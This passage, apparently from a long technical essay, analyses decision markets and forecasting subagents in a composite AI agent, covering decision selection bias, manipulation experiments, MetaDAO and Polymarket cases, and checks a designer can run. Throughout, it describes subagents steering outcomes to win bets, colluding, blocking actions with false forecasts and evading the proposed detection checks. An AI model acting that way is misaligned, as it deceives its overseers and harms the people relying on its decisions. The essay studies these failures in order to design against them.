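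A market with many small traders can forecast better because each trader has little effect on the final forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a market's forecast is close to an honest one. This gives designers a reason to keep any single subagent from supplying a large share of the forecast, though it doesn't limit what a subagent can do by acting.

### Rewards that always add up to zero

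Hudson gives an example in which a forecaster would let patients die to make its predictions more accurate. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy does best by predicting exactly 70%, because this is as close as it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care.

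The hospital could ask for separate forecasts with and without extra care. But the forecaster could then say that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, and the hospital would never test this claim.

Hudson's zero-sum scoring, which subtracts the others' average score from each forecaster's own, removes the incentive to lie here. Suppose one forecaster says 95% and another truthfully says 20%. If the hospital goes by the more hopeful forecast for each option, it gives the extra care, and the liar loses an average of 1.9 to its rival under the logarithmic score. If both make the same forecast, both score zero whatever happens to the patient, so neither can gain by changing the outcome.

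Unlike principal-aligned payments, this method doesn't need a scoring rule that specifies which outcomes are good. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can ensure honesty while letting the decision maker take the best action, whatever its preferences are.

The ordinary weight update is already a form of zero-sum scoring. Each round, the logarithm of a subagent's weight, minus the average logarithm of its rivals' weights, changes by exactly the reward Hudson proposes, computed with the logarithmic score. A designer who adopts zero-sum scoring may therefore be changing nothing. In the dinner example, A gained nearly all the weight under this rule because A knew how the private coin had landed and B didn't.

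Equal knowledge has to include knowledge of each other's plans. Suppose A and B both know that a repair normally works 90% of the time, but A secretly intends to botch it. A forecasts a 0.1 chance of success, and B forecasts 0.9. When the repair fails, A gains 2.2 at B's expense. If B had known what A intended, it would also have forecast 0.1, and A would have gained nothing.

Describing actions in more detail leaves less room for such plans. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying what they would order. A forecaster can still influence the meal, for example by predicting that the diner won't enjoy it, which leads them to order something cheap. The diner could instead ask about each dish at each restaurant. The list would be long, but Hudson shows that the search can repeatedly halve it, so a million options need only about 20 comparisons.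 Likewise, the robot could ask about a particular way of replacing the washer rather than about "repairing the tap", if it then follows that plan exactly.

Small differences in knowledge may be harmless. In one of Hudson's experiments, a single model produced two slightly different forecasts by randomly switching off parts of its network, and the training scored the forecasts against each other. This removed learned manipulation faster than training that only took away the incentive to manipulate. But because two forecasts from one model differ mostly by noise, the experiment didn't test subagents that know important things their rivals don't.

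The scheme also assumes that subagents don't collude. In the hiring example, if two experts both understated Jon's chances, either could gain 0.054 by telling the truth. But if each values having Ines hired instead of Jon at more than 0.054, neither has a reason to tell the truth.

If the manager uses the highest forecast for each candidate, one honest expert outside the group is enough to get Jon hired. Averaging the forecasts is less robust. Suppose three experts know that Ines has a 70% chance and Jon an 80% chance, but two of them report 10% for Jon. Even if the third reports 100% for Jon and 0% for Ines, the averages are 40% for Jon and 47% for Ines, so the manager hires Ines. The designer therefore needs at least one subagent that has the same knowledge as the others but different interests. Copies of the same model are a poor choice for this role, because they probably have the same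 goals and may be able to coordinate without communicating.

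## Prices that confirm themselves when nobody is manipulating

A decision market can recommend the wrong action even if every trader is honest and nobody cares which action wins. Its prices estimate how well things go when the decision maker takes an action, but the decision maker may take that action mostly when things are going well anyway.

### What follows a decision and what it causes

People with high levels of vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. They are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. So a bet that a stranger will die within a year, which counts only if the stranger has high vitamin D, should be cheap even if the vitamin does nothing. Although the price would forecast deaths well, it would be a poor reason to buy supplements.

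A conditional bet on welfare W under a policy A measures E(W | A), the welfare to expect on learning that the government has adopted A. Someone choosing a policy needs E(W | do(A)), the welfare to expect if the government adopts A regardless of the circumstances. The blogger Dynomight made this objection to conditional markets in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. Anders_H had already used it in a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, to argue that a society under futarchy could make a wrong decision.

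Hanson calls the gap decision selection bias. He explains in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, that it can arise when traders think the decision makers will use information that the traders don't have. His later post *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates this with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. In a simpler version, the company is in one of two equally likely situations, and only the board knows which.

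| Situation | Share price if the executive stays | Share price if the executive goes | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 110 | Keep |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | Dismiss |
| Average | 90 | 100 | |

For anyone who doesn't know the situation, dismissal is better by 10 on average. But the board keeps the executive only in situation 1, so traders should price the shares at 120 if the executive stays and 90 if not. A reader who took those prices as advice would keep the executive.

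### Two coins

Dynomight's coin example is meant to show that the bias can survive even when the market makes the decision and no board with private information is involved.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Traders buy shares in each coin, which pay 1 if that coin lands heads. The market flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

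Coin A is slightly better, but a trader who expects others to find out the truth about B should pay more for a share in B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will flip it and the share will pay 1. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the market won't flip it and the trader will get a refund.

Let q be the chance that the truth comes out before the decision, and suppose the market flips B if it hasn't. The market then refunds bets on B only when the truth comes out and is bad, which has a probability of 0.41 × q. A share in B is worth

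0.59 ÷ (1 − 0.41 × q)

| Chance that the truth comes out first | Value of a share in B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.94 |

Even a 5% chance puts B just ahead of A. Choosing B loses only one percentage point here, but the mistake can be larger. If q is 50%, traders should prefer a trick coin with only a 43% chance of being the kind that lands heads to A.

Dynomight also argues that no payment formula can make traders bid their true beliefs if the market refunds every bet when the final price is too low, because two traders who disagree only about the refunded cases have the same best bid. Chen and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove that a strictly proper decision market must give every action some chance of being chosen.

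This argument is about the accuracy of prices, but a decision maker may need only the right ranking. The coin example is meant to show that the ranking can be wrong too. Critics reply that the example works only for traders whose own bets don't determine the choice. If a trader accidentally pushes B into first place five minutes before the market closes, the high price is no longer evidence that somebody has examined the coin, so the trader should sell. Dynomight accepts that a trader who is sure to be last should bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last moment to bid.

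### The market built to test it

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up a real version of the coin market. Under the rules, which *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes, the truth about coin B would come out 24 hours before the market closed. According to *Experiments with Futarchy*, an article from Manifold's newsletter, the price of B quickly rose to 90%. Another user created derivative markets on both coins to try to close the gap, but it stayed large.

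By the time the market closed, traders knew what B was, so the final prices were no longer misleading. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the biased price determines the decision. Each day someone draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 settles the market immediately, a 2 reveals the truth about B, and any other number does nothing. The two events are equally likely to come first, so until one of them happens, a share in B is worth about 0.74.

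The Manifold article replies that the coin example is as contrived as a gerrymandered election. It says the result requires exact knowledge of the odds, a secret that is revealed before the decision, and a market whose prices make the decision. Exact knowledge seems unnecessary, since a trader only has to think that others may learn more. Letting prices make the decision is how futarchy's supporters intend it to work. Requiring the secret to be revealed before the decision is a real restriction, and Hanson's defense depends on it.

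A later Manifold experiment went better for futarchy. A user, Tumbles, played rock-paper-scissors against the site, fixing each move before opening markets on the three possible replies. The reply with the highest price at a set time became Manifold's move. Tumbles could also bet, except in the last 12 hours of a round. Manifold won the match 4–3, but a player choosing at random would win such a match half the time.

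### The Bronze Bull

The coin example depends on a secret that somebody may discover. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that traders can produce the bias without a secret, through a shared belief about what a decision means.

Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a huge bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Suppose every trader knows the bull would do slightly more harm than good, but also believes that the market approves such extravagance only when the economy is strong. Traders should then expect high welfare if the bull is approved and low welfare if it is rejected, so the price of welfare conditional on approval is higher and the market approves the bull.

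The article's model splits the difference between the two prices into a signal and an effect:

price gap = (welfare in good times − welfare in bad times) × (chance of good times given approval − chance of good times given rejection) + effect of the policy

Suppose welfare is 1 in good times and 0.5 in bad times, and the two are equally likely. The bull lowers welfare by 0.05 in either case. In the table, the market's chances of approving the bull in good times and in bad times always add up to 100%.

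| Chance of approval in good times | Price if approved | Price if rejected | Price gap | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 60% | 0.75 | 0.70 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.60 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

Even the weak association in the second row reverses the advice. In the last row, traders think that only a desperate country builds bulls. The rows differ only in what traders take the bull's approval to mean. Economists call this a sunspot equilibrium, an outcome that depends on a shared belief about something irrelevant.

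The same bias can block a useful policy. Suppose a bailout would raise welfare by 0.05, but approving one suggests that a crisis is near. With the association in the last row, the prices are 0.65 for approval and 0.90 for rejection.

The signal is strongest when traders are unsure about the economy. If the chance of approval in good times is 80%, the signal adds 0.30 to the price gap when good and bad times are equally likely, but only 0.02 when traders are 99% sure of good times. Markets are therefore most exposed to the bias when knowledge is scattered among traders, which is also when combining it would be most useful.

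### Who could profit by correcting the price

Approvals come mostly in good times, so approval shares pay 0.85 on average and rejection shares pay 0.60, matching their prices. A trader who is right about the bull's effect but ignores the signal values approval at 0.70 and rejection at 0.75, and so thinks both prices are wrong. If the trader sells approval shares until the price falls to 0.80, each share sold at that price loses an average of 0.05. Buying rejection shares at 0.65 loses the same amount.

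*Futarchy is parasitic* adds that the belief survives because it helps informed traders use their money efficiently. A trader who expects bad times can bet on rejection, which is now more likely than approval, and have less money tied up in bets that the market refunds. This part of the argument looks weaker, because the shared belief means the price already reflects some of what the trader knows. In the example, a trader who knows bad times are coming gains an average of 0.08 for each rejection share sold at 0.60. With no association between approval and good times, the price would be 0.75 and the average gain 0.125, although the market would refund more of the bets.

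A larger gap in the argument is that the model assumes approval is associated with good times instead of deriving this from the trading. If the market always takes the action with the higher price, then at prices of 0.85 and 0.60 it approves the bull in good times and bad. Approval is then no evidence of good times, and its price should fall to 0.70.

The bull can still win. The price for rejection may stay at 0.60. The market never rejects the bull, so it refunds every bet on what would follow a rejection, and traders can go on believing that only a disaster would lead to one. Nobody is lying here, but the loophole is the same one that let a rich trader hold down the price of taking the 10.

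Small traders can't profit from correcting the error in this version, but a trader with enough money could. By buying rejection shares until their price passes 0.70, the trader would make the market reject the bull, and those shares would then be worth 0.75 on average. The trader would have to hold the price there until the market closes, which is difficult because others may take the rise as news of bad times and sell.

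### Hanson's reply

*Futarchy's Minor Flaw* accepts that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased. It locates the cause in a sequence of three steps: traders set the prices, new information may then appear, and that information may influence the decision. The remedy is to avoid the sequence. Hanson had proposed ways of doing so in the 2002 slides and in two papers published in 2006, and has since added others:

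- **Share what the deciders know.** They can publish their information, or they and their advisers can trade in the market, so that prices reflect it.
- **Decide at a known time, straight after measuring the prices.** *Decision Selection Bias* suggests measuring them over a short, announced period, and paying more for information just beforehand to draw out anything traders are holding back.
- **Make waiting an option.** If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can choose each day between coin A, coin B and waiting. An agent that could wait for the truth about B would get heads 83.6% of the time, by flipping B if it always lands heads and A otherwise. A separate price for waiting would show this value, which the original market mixes into the price of B.
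- **Make some decisions at random.** For example, a government could roll two dice and flip a coin to decide the policy if both show a one. Prices for bets that count only in that case would measure what the policy causes.

Random choices can be harmful, so *Decision Selection Bias* suggests using randomness only to reject about 5% of the changes the market would have accepted. A government would then occasionally miss a good policy but never adopt one that the market had rejected.

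Hanson also thinks the problem is rare. The chief executive example in *Decision Selection Bias* is a deliberate worst case. Hanson repeats it with many other correlations between the two share prices, and most do not produce the wrong advice. But he ends by saying that theory has limits and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides agree that decision markets estimate welfare given a decision, and that these estimates mislead when the decision reflects information missing from the prices. They disagree about whether any information is missing when market prices determine the decision.

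Hanson argues that if the closing prices fix the decision, someone who has seen the prices learns nothing more from the decision. *Futarchy is parasitic* replies that each trader bets without knowing what the others know, so the outcome still looks informative to each of them. Hanson seems right about the action the market chooses, provided the decision follows at once. But the price of the other action depends on what traders think it would mean if the market chose that action, which they know it won't, and deciding at once doesn't test that belief.

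Random rejection does test it. If a coin flip or a die sometimes stops the bull, rejection shares bought at 0.60 pay 0.75 on average in those cases, so traders have a reason to raise the price. A reader of *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would have to count only when the rejection was random. They would if the market itself also rejected some bulls in bad times, because those cases would lower the average. Random rejection doesn't help with the bailout, which the market never approves. *Futarchy is parasitic* also objects that "adopting" and "rejecting" are labels, since a government that rejects a stimulus could equally be described as adopting austerity.

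The article also argues that occasional random decisions in both directions would achieve little. If a coin flip replaces the market's choice 5% of the time, the signal in the example falls only from 0.30 to 0.285. The government would have to flip the coin in more than 83% of cases before the market rejected the bull. The article also warns of the danger that rich companies would buy influence if bets counted only after a random draw. It concludes from these problems that no payment scheme can both reveal what a policy causes and let anyone act on that information.

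That conclusion is too strong. The 83% figure assumes that every settled bet counts equally, but Chen and colleagues' rule pays more when the action was unlikely. If a coin still decided 5% of cases, a bet on the bull would count about 1.03 times after an ordinary approval and 40 times after the coin overrode a rejection. Approvals in bad times would be rarer but count for more, and the average value of an approval share would be 0.70, its causal value. The rule has the drawbacks described earlier, but it lets the decision maker act on the prices.

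*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* argues that ordinary markets already contain some of this randomness, because people and institutions don't always do what prices favor. When President Trump announced tariffs, the post says, share prices moved only about a tenth as much as they would have if traders had expected the tariffs to last. Traders expected the government to respond to a fall in prices, but weren't certain that it would. A commenter points out that the comparison with evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges an action by what taking it would indicate, can mislead. Evidential and causal decision theory agree about everyday choices, while the two kinds of market disagree about them. People usually know their own reasons for a decision, but a trader has to guess at the reasons behind a market's choice.

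Neither side has much evidence about how often the bias matters. Hanson's drawings vary the correlations but don't show which ones are common in politics, where sponsors may favor proposals that signal confidence. *Futarchy is parasitic* cites markets at Ford in which employees bet on whether customers would like a new feature if the company tested it. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. Employees may have reasoned that if Ford tested a feature, its managers must know something good about it. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who studied the markets, learned from Ford that some of these features had never gone to customers and that the company may have canceled the bets. If the records show those canceled bets as failures, the employees may not have been overoptimistic.

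### A convention among subagents

The household robot can develop its own version of the bull. Half of its days are quiet and half are busy. It finishes its chores on 90% of quiet days and 50% of busy ones, and polishing the silver lowers either figure by 5 percentage points. Each morning, a subagent chosen by lottery reads the owner's calendar, which is right 80% of the time about whether the day will be quiet or busy. By convention, that subagent has the robot polish the silver if the calendar shows a quiet day.

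The robot then finishes its chores on 77% of the days when it polishes and 58% of the days when it doesn't. A subagent that forecasts these two figures keeps its weight. Suppose subagent C knows only what polishing does, so it forecasts 65% with polishing and 70% without, the rates the robot would get if it polished every day or never. C loses an average of 0.033 nats a day to the others, so the ratio of its weight to theirs halves about every three weeks.

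A subagent that understands both the convention and the harm will also forecast 77% and 58%, because those forecasts score best. The agent's combined forecast may therefore not show that polishing is harmful, even when several subagents understand that it is. No subagent has steered anything to win a bet, and an auditor would find the forecasts well calibrated.

If the designer has the robot take whichever action has the higher combined forecast, it will polish every day. Its success rate will fall to 65%, and the forecasts for polishing will follow, but the forecast for leaving the silver alone can stay at 58% because the robot never tries it. An honest forecast of 70% from C would change the decision only if C had more than 58% of the weight, and C has been losing weight since the convention began. If the robot skipped polishing at random on 5% of days, C could regain influence, but even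 from equal weights it would typically need about 11 skipped days, which would take about seven months, to reach 58% of the weight.

The designer can follow Hanson's advice to share what the deciders know more easily than a government can. This is easy when the relevant information is a calendar, since the program can show the reading to every subagent and score forecasts given that reading. The subagents would then not have to infer from the polishing that the day looked quiet. The robot would still need to leave the silver alone on some quiet-looking days to learn that it does better without polishing. Sharing is much harder if a subagent's reasons for choosing are hidden in a neural network, because the other subagents can see only its choice and not the information behind it.

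## Evidence from experiments and live markets, and signs of steering

In theory, bettors who can influence the outcome of a bet will steer it whenever doing so is profitable. In experiments, some people do this, but many ignore the opportunity. In live markets, the best-known attempts to buy a decision have failed, but bettors seem to have often steered outcomes when a few seconds of trading could settle a bet.

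### Lone traders and pairs

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested whether people exploit refunded bets. Each participant saw two urns of 100 balls and learned how many balls in each were black, either 32 or 68. An automated decision maker, designed to try to draw a black ball, ran a market on each urn using Hanson's market scoring rule. As in the hiring example, a trader could sometimes earn more by pushing down the price of the better urn so that the decision maker drew from the worse one.

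The researchers did a lot to encourage lying. They turned away nearly half of the applicants for failing a test on the rules, and they displayed the expected payout in each market. On average, manipulation returned about five times as much as honesty.

In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone for eight rounds. Each faced one of four decision rules.

| How the decision maker chose | Participants | Worse urn had the higher price | Decision maker chose the worse urn |
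|---|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% | – |
| At random | 85 | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Usually the higher price | 134 | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always the higher price | 112 | 21.8% | 21.8% |

Lone traders steered the decision, but not often. They ranked the urns wrongly in more than a sixth of rounds even when they had nothing to gain, and the chance to influence the decision added only about three or four percentage points. The effect was larger in rounds where lying paid, with wrong rankings rising from roughly a fifth to roughly a quarter when the decision always followed the higher price. That rule made no clear difference in rounds where lying didn't pay, which suggests that the traders were responding to the incentive and weren't just confused.

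The last column seems to count against choosing at random, and Teschner and colleagues conclude that a decision maker does better by always following the prices. But the experiment was a weak test of this remedy. The figures imply that the decision maker followed the higher price only about two thirds of the time, whereas Chen and colleagues' rule can work when the decision maker follows it 95% of the time. That rule also requires dividing payments by the probability of the choice, which the experiment doesn't seem to have done.

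In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs with a time limit. The decision maker either chose at random or always followed the higher price, and prices were about equally accurate in both cases. Teschner and colleagues conclude that adding a second trader eliminates manipulation, because the first trader can no longer be sure of making the last trade.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Following the higher price had raised lone traders' total pricing error across both markets by 5.7 points. For pairs, the estimated change was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −10 to +9. The second trader may have removed the effect, or the sample may have been too small to show it.

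People may also be worse at this than subagents would be. Teschner and colleagues admit that they felt tempted to trade honestly during test runs, because pushing a price toward what one believes is an ingrained habit. Selection among subagents need not preserve that habit. Participants also had only eight rounds to learn. Traders on the American Civics Exchange, a market in political outcomes that awarded prizes according to prices on a set date, learned within the first month to move prices just before the deadline. The exchange responded by closing at a random, unannounced time.

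### When traders care about the decision

The urn traders cared only about their winnings. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, also gave some traders a stake in the decision. In each of 196 markets, eight traders bet on which of three states was true. Each trader knew one state that was false, and together they knew enough to identify the true one. Four managers then looked at the prices and voted on a policy. In some markets, two of the traders would earn a large bonus if the managers chose the policy suited to a state those two knew was false.

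Without such manipulators, the true state had the highest price in more than 90% of markets. This fell to 75% when everyone knew manipulators were present, and to 68% when the others knew only that there was an even chance of it. The manipulators earned an average of 605 units in the first case and 667 in the second. They would have earned about 250 by doing nothing, assuming the managers then chose the right policy.

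These bets weren't refunded, so the manipulators risked real losses, yet they still came out ahead against six honest traders. They succeeded mostly in hiding the truth rather than in making their preferred state look most likely. Hiding the truth may be enough for a subagent that wants to block an action.

Suspicion of manipulation was also harmful. When managers knew only that manipulators might be present, they often ignored accurate prices, and in markets without manipulators they earned 37% less than they could have with the right policy. A composite agent that learns to distrust its own forecasts could likewise lose much of their value, even if no subagent is steering.

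### Attempts to buy a decision

MetaDAO, a crypto organization, has made decisions by futarchy since November 2023. Each proposal opens two markets in the organization's token, one conditional on the proposal passing and the other on it failing. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, a proposal passed if the pass price, averaged over three days, was at least 3% above the fail price. Traders in these markets can refuse powerful bidders, as they did when they turned down an offer by the investment firm Pantera Capital to buy tokens, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*.

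Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* gives the founders' account of an early attempt to buy a decision. Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 worth of tokens below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to raise the pass price, but the proposal failed. Since failure cancels trades in the pass market, Hawkins probably got most of the money back.

In a bolder attempt on July 31, 2026, an attacker proposed that Umbra, a privacy project that uses MetaDAO's markets, transfer nearly its whole treasury ($1.57 million) to the attacker's own wallet. Blockworks' *The Market Said No* reports that the attacker tried to manipulate the prices and failed.

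These failures are encouraging, but both proposals were obviously bad for token holders, so other traders had a clear reason to bet against them. If someone bought approval for a plausible but overpriced contract, the result would look like an ordinary decision. Averaging prices over several days helps only if other traders push the price back during that time. In a simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), a rich and biased bettor moved the price in proportion to its share of the market's money. The distortion lasted longer when other bettors followed the price or were slow to learn.

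*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* works out what such an attack might cost. Suppose someone proposes that an organization pay $1 million to their own consulting company for work it doesn't need. The organization's token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes, and the proposal passes only if the pass price is 2% above the fail price. The proposer therefore has to buy every token offered at $1.02, overpaying by $0.04 each time. If others sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 on them but still comes out $600,000 ahead. Others would have to sell 25 million tokens to make the attack unprofitable.

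Holders may not sell that many tokens, because some value the token well above its market price and would rather keep it even if they expect the payment to do some harm. Letting people who own no tokens bet against the proposal brings in more money, but these bettors risk a loss if the proposal turns out to be better than it looks.

A reader replied that holders would discount the token by far more than one payment costs, because an organization that approves one such payment will probably approve others. The reader recalled a developer who asked the cooperative behind the Kleros project for a job at an inflated salary. The direct cost might have been 1–2% of the token's value, but the reader would have sold at a discount of 5–10% if the proposal had passed.

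| Value of the token if the proposal passes | Overpayment per token | Cost if others sell 10 million | Sales that would make the attack unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.98 | $0.04 | $400,000 | 25 million |
| $0.95 | $0.07 | $700,000 | 14.3 million |
| $0.92 | $0.10 | $1,000,000 | 10 million |
| $0.90 | $0.12 | $1,200,000 | 8.3 million |

At 10 million sales, the reader's argument works against the attack only if the discount is at least 8%, but a larger discount should also lead more people to sell.

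The post's author answered that the same test applies to each proposal separately, so approving one doesn't make the next more likely to pass. Approval may be evidence that the organization was already easy to exploit. In that case, the discount comes from decision selection bias, and a market that removed the bias would lose this protection. Holders who value the token far above its price might still refuse to sell. The reader's argument seems strongest for blatant theft, as at Umbra, and weakest for a slight overpayment that looks like a normal business decision.

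A proposer can also win without distorting any price. In another of the post's examples, a company that supports trading in the token asks for a $500,000 grant, although its services are worth only $100,000. It threatens to withdraw its support if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the fail price to $0.965, so an accurate pass price of $0.99 is enough to win. A subagent could also win by making the alternatives to its preferred action worse. For example, if A will botch any steam cleaning, an accurate forecast favors the brush.

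### Bets that the bettor can settle

The clearest evidence of steering comes from a bet on the price of Bitcoin. In February 2026, Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain, launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price. Someone who bets on it can buy or sell Bitcoin just before the deadline to change the result.

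Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. After the launch, net buying or selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the five minutes. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in rounds still close to even, where a push was most likely to change the winner. In those rounds, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news should have lasted.

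To find the rounds most likely to include a push, the researchers divided net trading in the last ten seconds by the typical amount in a ten-second period earlier in the same round. They labeled the top tenth, 1,613 rounds, as manipulated. This measure doesn't use the contract's price or the result.

| Chance the market gave the favorite | Underdog's wins in other rounds | Underdog's wins after a push in its favor |
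|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

The researchers then identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that had traded in at least five of the labeled rounds and made at least $2,000 in total from them. These accounts gained $8.2 million in those rounds over two months and roughly broke even in other rounds. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the labeled rounds, and market makers, who constantly offer to buy and sell, lost most of the rest.

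The $8.2 million is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dai and colleagues selected the accounts by their profits in those same rounds. Some honest traders will also, by chance, profit in any given tenth of the rounds and break even in the others. The reversals and the underdogs' wins don't depend on this selection, and they show that large trades just before the deadline often changed the winner. They don't show who placed those trades or why.

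In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price over a period before the deadline, and it soon set that period at 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. In the months before the change, pushes against a favorite with at least a 90% chance succeeded 27% of the time. Afterward they succeeded 2.5% of the time, close to the 2.0% rate in rounds without a push. A group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in labeled rounds over 79 days before the change, but only $8,000 over an equally long period afterward. Some of that drop probably occurred because the accounts had been lucky earlier, but luck doesn't explain the fall in the pushes' success rate.

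A designer can use the same remedy when a bet depends on something a subagent can temporarily change. For example, the robot could judge a carpet by inspecting it several times over a day instead of once at a known time.

Some events are much easier to control than the price of Bitcoin. In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques (2026) mention a chief executive of a large crypto exchange who settled bets on what would be said in an earnings call by reading out the whole list of words at the end. They don't say that the executive had placed a bet, but anyone with the same control could have. They also cite prosecutions over rigged pitches in American baseball, where a player can throw one bad pitch with little effect on the game.

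Following the model of insurance law, Macey and Enriques would bar exchanges from listing bets whose outcome one person or a small group can decide. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 voided policies on the lives of strangers, since the holder would profit from the death. This is another argument for restricting what a composite agent's subagents may bet on, since such a rule doesn't require proof that a particular subagent meant to steer.

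The same problem can arise when a company lets employees bet on their own projects. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modeled this in a 2007 paper, "Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets", which examines how much manipulation to expect and how it affects prices. A simple example shows how a small bet can do a lot of damage. Suppose an employee holds 100 shares that each pay $1 if a project finishes late. Raising the chance of a delay by a fraction d takes effort that costs the employee 500 × d² dollars, so the gain is

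100 × d − 500 × d²

The employee makes the largest profit, $5, by raising the chance of a delay by 10 percentage points. If a delay costs the company $50,000, that increase costs it $5,000 on average. With only 10 shares, the employee would raise the chance by just one point. Limiting the size of bets therefore reduces sabotage, but even a tiny stake can make some sabotage profitable.

### Comparing rounds with and without control

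The designer of a composite agent can check for steering in a way that isn't possible in a public market, by deciding which subagent controls each action. The designer then compares a subagent's average logarithmic score in rounds it controlled with its average in rounds a rival controlled. The subagent that chose dinner by flipping a private coin would average −0.01 when it had control and −0.69 when a rival chose at random.

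A gap doesn't prove that a subagent is steering, as these four cases show.

| Subagent | Average score in control | Average score when a rival is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses dinner with a private coin | −0.01 | −0.69 |
| Knows that loaves turn out well 90% of the time, whoever bakes | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Takes control only when the flour is fresh, which raises the chance of a good loaf from 50% to 95% | −0.20 | −0.69 |
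| Makes repairs that work 95% of the time, while its rivals' work 50% of the time | −0.20 | −0.69 |

The subagent that waits for fresh flour has a gap because it takes control on days when the result is easier to predict. Assigning control at random removes this gap, since fresh flour is then equally likely whichever subagent is in control. The comparison should also cover only one kind of action. Otherwise, a subagent that always bakes when in control will seem to be steering just because it doesn't understand mending.

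The dinner lottery is random, but its odds depend on the subagents' weights. If A gains weight over a year, it will control more rounds late in the year, when the robot's tasks may have become easier to forecast. The designer can avoid this imbalance by setting aside some rounds in which every subagent has a fixed chance of control. Since this sometimes gives control to a subagent nobody trusts, those rounds should involve decisions where mistakes do little harm, but then a subagent that steers only decisions where mistakes do serious harm would pass the test.

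Random assignment doesn't remove the skilled repairer's gap, because its repairs are better. To tell the skilled repairer apart from the subagent with the coin, the designer can have A write down its plan, show the plan to every subagent before they bet, and let B carry it out. As with the leaking tap, A should keep its advantage only if it comes from skill. This test can be unfair to a subagent whose skill is hard to put into words.

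The comparison can also miss real steering:

- **Constant control.** If A cooks every evening, there are no other rounds to compare.
- **Influence without control.** A can affect a rival's action by giving false forecasts, hiding a tool or making a deal with that rival. It then scores well in both kinds of round, so the gap is small.
- **Occasional steering.** Suppose A uses its coin in only a tenth of the rounds it controls and has no advantage in the rest. It gains about 0.07 nats on its rivals per controlled round, which typically raises its weight from half to 99% in about 68 such rounds. If honest disagreements make A's lead vary by about 0.4 nats from round to round, the designer needs roughly 300 rounds of each kind to distinguish the gap from chance.

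In the last case, A would take over long before the check caught it. It is safer to run the check during a trial period, before scores affect any subagent's weight.

A designer who tests many subagents will also find some large gaps by luck. For example, a designer who tests 100 honest subagents and flags any gap more than two standard errors above zero will flag about two of them. The designer should therefore use one set of rounds to pick suspects and a fresh set to test them. The profits of the 821 Polymarket accounts would be stronger evidence if Dai and colleagues had done this.

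### Untried actions and unlikely wins

Comparing scores will not reveal a subagent that blocks an action with a false forecast, because the forecast is never scored if the action is not taken. The designer can instead list the actions that the agent never takes and check whether the agent would take them without one subagent's forecasts.

Suppose subagent A has a weight of 0.2 and gives steam a 1% chance of removing a stain, while its rivals give steam 80% and everyone gives the brush 70%. The combined forecast for steam is 64%, so the robot uses the brush. Without A, the forecast for steam would be 80%, and the robot would use steam. A alone is preventing the robot from testing A's forecast for steam, so the designer should arrange a test.

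This check fails if two subagents block the same action. If A and C each have a weight of 0.2 and both give steam 1%, leaving out either one raises the combined forecast only to 60%, and neither seems responsible. The designer would have to leave out groups of subagents as well. The check also doesn't distinguish false warnings from true ones. One cautious subagent may be the reason an agent never leaves the stove unattended, and testing that subagent's forecast would mean leaving the stove unattended, which could start a fire.

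Another warning sign is that a subagent gains most of its weight from events to which its rivals gave a low probability. The designer can check how much of each subagent's total gain in log-odds came from events its rivals gave less than a 10% chance. The subagent that picked one of a hundred dishes at random would stand out, since it gained 4.6 nats in a single evening.

But a subagent can gain as much from a series of mild surprises. If it correctly predicts ten events with near certainty, and its rivals give each a 63% chance, it also gains about 4.6 nats. A coin flip that decides between two dishes would also escape this check, because the rivals give each dish a 50% chance. The check can also flag honest subagents, since the most valuable forecaster may be the only one that foresees a burst pipe.

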